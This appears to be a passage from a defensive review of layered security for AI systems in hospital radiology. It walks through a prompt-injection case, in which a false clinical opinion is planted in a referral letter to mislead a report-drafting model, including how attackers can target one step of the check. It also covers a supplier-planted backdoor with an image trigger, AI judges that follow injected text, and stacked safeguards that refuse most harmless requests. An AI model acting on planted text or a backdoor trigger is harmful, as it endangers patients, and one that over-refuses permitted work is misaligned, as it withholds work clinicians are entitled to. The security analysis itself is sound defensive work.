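A single administrator account can undo nearly every layer. If it controls the archive, the signing keys, the logs, the agent's permissions and the backups, whoever steals its password can alter a scan, sign it again and delete the evidence. If the chance of such a theft is 1% a year, adding more layers under that account cannot bring the yearly risk below 1%. Separate accounts for backups and signing keys, and a rule that two people must approve changes to them, would remove this shared point of failure. Nobody seems to have measured how often hospitals rely on one account, or on one vendor for both the model and its monitor.

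Layers can also fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them, and a hospital cannot remove that difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that some harmful requests were more likely to get past each safeguard, which explained 71% of the association among the six weaker safeguards. Similarly, small, faint tumours are hard for both AI and radiologists.

### A false opinion in a referral letter

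A patient has a CT scan to follow up a lung nodule. Someone with access to the referring practice's letters adds a sentence to the patient's referral letter saying regional specialists have agreed the nodule is an old scar and needs no further scans. A VLM reads the letter and the images and drafts the report.

The letter passes access control because it comes from a genuine practice. The scan's signature is valid because nobody has altered the images. The sandbox has nothing to block, since an ordinary letter goes in and an ordinary report comes out. A filter that looks for commands finds none. PromptArmor was the best existing defence in the main test by Sakib and colleagues, but it flagged none of the misleading passages in their two other question sets.

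A check against the patient's findings is the first safeguard that deals with what the letter claims. All three of its steps have to work. Where a system had followed the false text, the software classified that text as an opinion 97% of the time, sent 96% of those records on for checking, and rejected the false text in 87% of the records it checked. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall removal rate of about 81%. An attacker who knows about the check can target one step, for example by wording the opinion as a finding. Such attacks succeeded 3% to 14% of the time with the check and 19% to 52% without it.

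In this case, the result depends on where the findings come from. If the hospital's own earlier report records that the nodule has doubled in size, the checker has good grounds to reject "old scar". If the letter also states that the nodule has not changed, and the software accepts this as a finding, the attacker has supplied both the false opinion and the evidence for it. Sakib and colleagues exclude altered findings from the scope of their defence and say that these must be checked at the source. The hospital's software should therefore fetch earlier reports directly from the archive.

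Output checks miss the error because "stable scar, no follow-up" is normal wording for a report. A rule that outside text can never lower a scan's priority prevents a delay but leaves the report wrong. The radiologist is the last safeguard and will probably see the nodule, but may accept the letter's explanation of it. Comparing the new scan with an old one would expose the lie, but if this is the patient's first scan, the false opinion could get past every layer.

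### A backdoored model from a supplier

A hospital buys a model that flags bleeding on head CTs. Someone at the supplier has planted a backdoor that lowers the model's bleeding score to almost zero whenever a small mark appears in the corner of the image.

The best time to stop a backdoor is before purchase. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends checking where the training data came from, then the model's own history and behaviour. Records of the data's and model's origins could reveal that the product is built on an altered public model, but they would reveal little if the attacker works for the supplier and writes them. An accuracy test on local scans misses the backdoor, while a test designed to find backdoors might catch it, though the evidence for such tests comes from language models.

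A safe file format stops hidden code but leaves the backdoor in the weights. The sandbox lets the low score out.

The attacker still has to get the mark into a patient's scan, and other layers can block that step. Adding it in the archive requires write permission there and would break the scanner's signature. These controls leave the backdoor in place but block one way of using it. They don't help if scans already contain the trigger, such as a feature typical of one make of scanner, because the attacker then never needs access to the hospital. Abtahi and colleagues also warn of triggers linked to particular groups of patients.

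Once the model is in use, comparing its results with those of another supplier's product might reveal an attack. Abtahi and colleagues propose this for supplier attacks, but describe it as theoretical and have not assessed its cost. The comparison fails if both products were built on the same compromised model. A radiologist who reads every head CT should still see a clear bleed, and a maximum waiting time limits how long the scan can go unread.

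Purchase checks may stop the backdoor, archive controls may keep it from being triggered, and the radiologist limits the harm. If all of these fail, discovery could take a long time. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, based on expert judgement, that detecting a compromised model shared by many institutions would take more than a year. The hospital can then use its inventory and logs to identify which patients to recall, but only as far back as it has kept those records.

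### Ordering defences by their place in the workflow

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, published in October 2026, arranges its defences in the order they apply to a request. Access control verifies the user and limits the number of requests. Input checks screen the text before it reaches the model. Output checks confirm that any action the model proposes is within its permissions. A person then approves high-impact actions, such as changing a clinical record, and a final filter screens the response to the user.

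The Vienna list groups defences by type instead. Access control and human approval are system-level controls, input screening is an architectural safeguard, and output checks can be either. Adversarial testing is not one of the four stages, but the framework recommends it before deployment and again during use. Runtime sandboxing is missing altogether, so a hospital that followed only the four stages could end up running a malicious model file with access to its whole network.

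The workflow order is more useful for finding gaps, because staff can follow a letter or a scan from one stage to the next and ask what would stop it. The Vienna list makes it easier to see when a whole type of protection is missing. The October framework also specifies who is responsible for each measure. For example, developers screen inputs, while hospital IT staff manage logins and request limits.

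Its approval stage suits agents better than report drafting. A response that involves no action skips approval and goes straight to the final filter, which checks for harmful content and sensitive information and so would miss a false "no abnormality". For the approval stage to cover reports, radiology departments would have to treat signing one as a high-impact action.

The paper describes the framework's layers as independent but does not test this. If language models screen both the input and the output, Yang's results suggest that the two screens would give noticeably less protection than two independent layers. The paper calls the framework conceptual and in need of validation in real hospitals.

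Yeo and Choi (2025), in *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks*, divide the input stage more finely, separating the arrival of outside material, its preparation, and the point where software combines it with the model's instructions. They consider the last critical. Their division is more useful than their attack results, which come from older models and incomplete logs.

### What another layer costs

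Each layer adds false alarms. Three checks that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless scans would together flag 5.9% if their errors were independent. In a department that does 300 scans a day, staff would have to review about 18 false alarms a day, compared with 6 from a single check. The total is lower when the checks wrongly flag the same scans, so layers that differ enough to catch each other's misses also tend to produce more false alarms.

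Combining layers can also cause false alarms that no single layer raises. In the tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the unprotected model refused 8% of 100 harmless requests, and the worst single safeguard raised this to 39%. With all seven safeguards, the model refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused on its own. On a second set of harmless requests designed to look suspicious, it refused 398 of 400. A radiology department would be unlikely to keep using a system that refused so many harmless requests.

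Three four-second checks delay a scan by 12 seconds if they run one after another, but by only four if they run side by side. Waiting for a person at night can take far longer than any of the software checks. The hospital also has to decide what happens to scans when a check crashes. Letting them through unchecked gives an attacker a reason to crash it, while holding them can leave a stroke patient waiting. Sending them straight to a radiologist, marked as not analysed, avoids both problems as long as someone is on duty.

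Attackers can also target the safeguards, which are themselves software. A filter that inspects scans has to open DICOM files, so it needs a decoder, which may have the same flaws as the one it protects. A monitor that reads every report holds a copy of the patient data. An AI judge reads the attacker's text and may follow instructions in it.

A safeguard's version can change without warning. In 50 of 112 batches, one of Yang's judges ran on a different version from the one requested, and in 36 of those batches the difference was visible only in the log of individual calls. A hospital should therefore record the version of each AI safeguard and of the model it protects.

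### Where to start with each type of system

Ransomware and data theft are the documented attacks on hospitals, so backups, multifactor login and network separation come first whatever AI a department uses. The order after that depends on the worst thing an attacker could do with the AI system. This ordering is a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody has compared different orders in a hospital.

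| Priority | Classifier | VLM that drafts reports | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restrict who can write to the archive | Have a radiologist read the images before signing any report | Remove every permission and connection the task does not need |
| 2 | Set a maximum wait for every scan | Take earlier findings from the hospital's own records | Check each action with fixed rules |
| 3 | Check the model's origin and run it in a sandbox | Cover text in images that the model does not need | Separate the part that reads outside text from the part that acts |
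| 4 | Sign images at the scanner | Test with false opinions as well as commands | Require approval for actions that are hard to undo |
| 5 | Consider robust training | Add a filter for commands | Add an AI judge |

The classifier's only possible failure is a wrong score, and an attacker who wants one for a particular patient usually has to alter the scan. Archive permissions address both pixel changes and forgeries without reducing accuracy. A maximum wait for a radiologist's reading limits the harm from a wrong score whatever caused it, including a backdoor or an ordinary error. Robust training comes last because it can make the model worse for every patient. It would be a higher priority if the classifier removed scans from the radiologist's queue, since nobody would then see its mistakes.

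A VLM can write a plausible false sentence, and no software check reliably recognises one. The radiologist's own reading of the images therefore ranks first in the table, despite the time it takes. Using the hospital's records for earlier findings comes next because it removes false evidence that could mislead the model, the checker and the radiologist together. A command filter ranks last because it does little against false clinical opinions, but a department may well install it early because it is cheap and stops crude attacks.

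For an agent, fixed limits come before any attempt to recognise an attack. They work however convincing the hostile text is, and they are unlikely to share a language model's weaknesses. Approval comes fourth so that staff review only the actions that the first three measures leave open. An AI judge may still catch a harmful action that the rules allow, such as marking a suspected stroke as routine. An agent that drafts reports also needs the measures in the VLM column.
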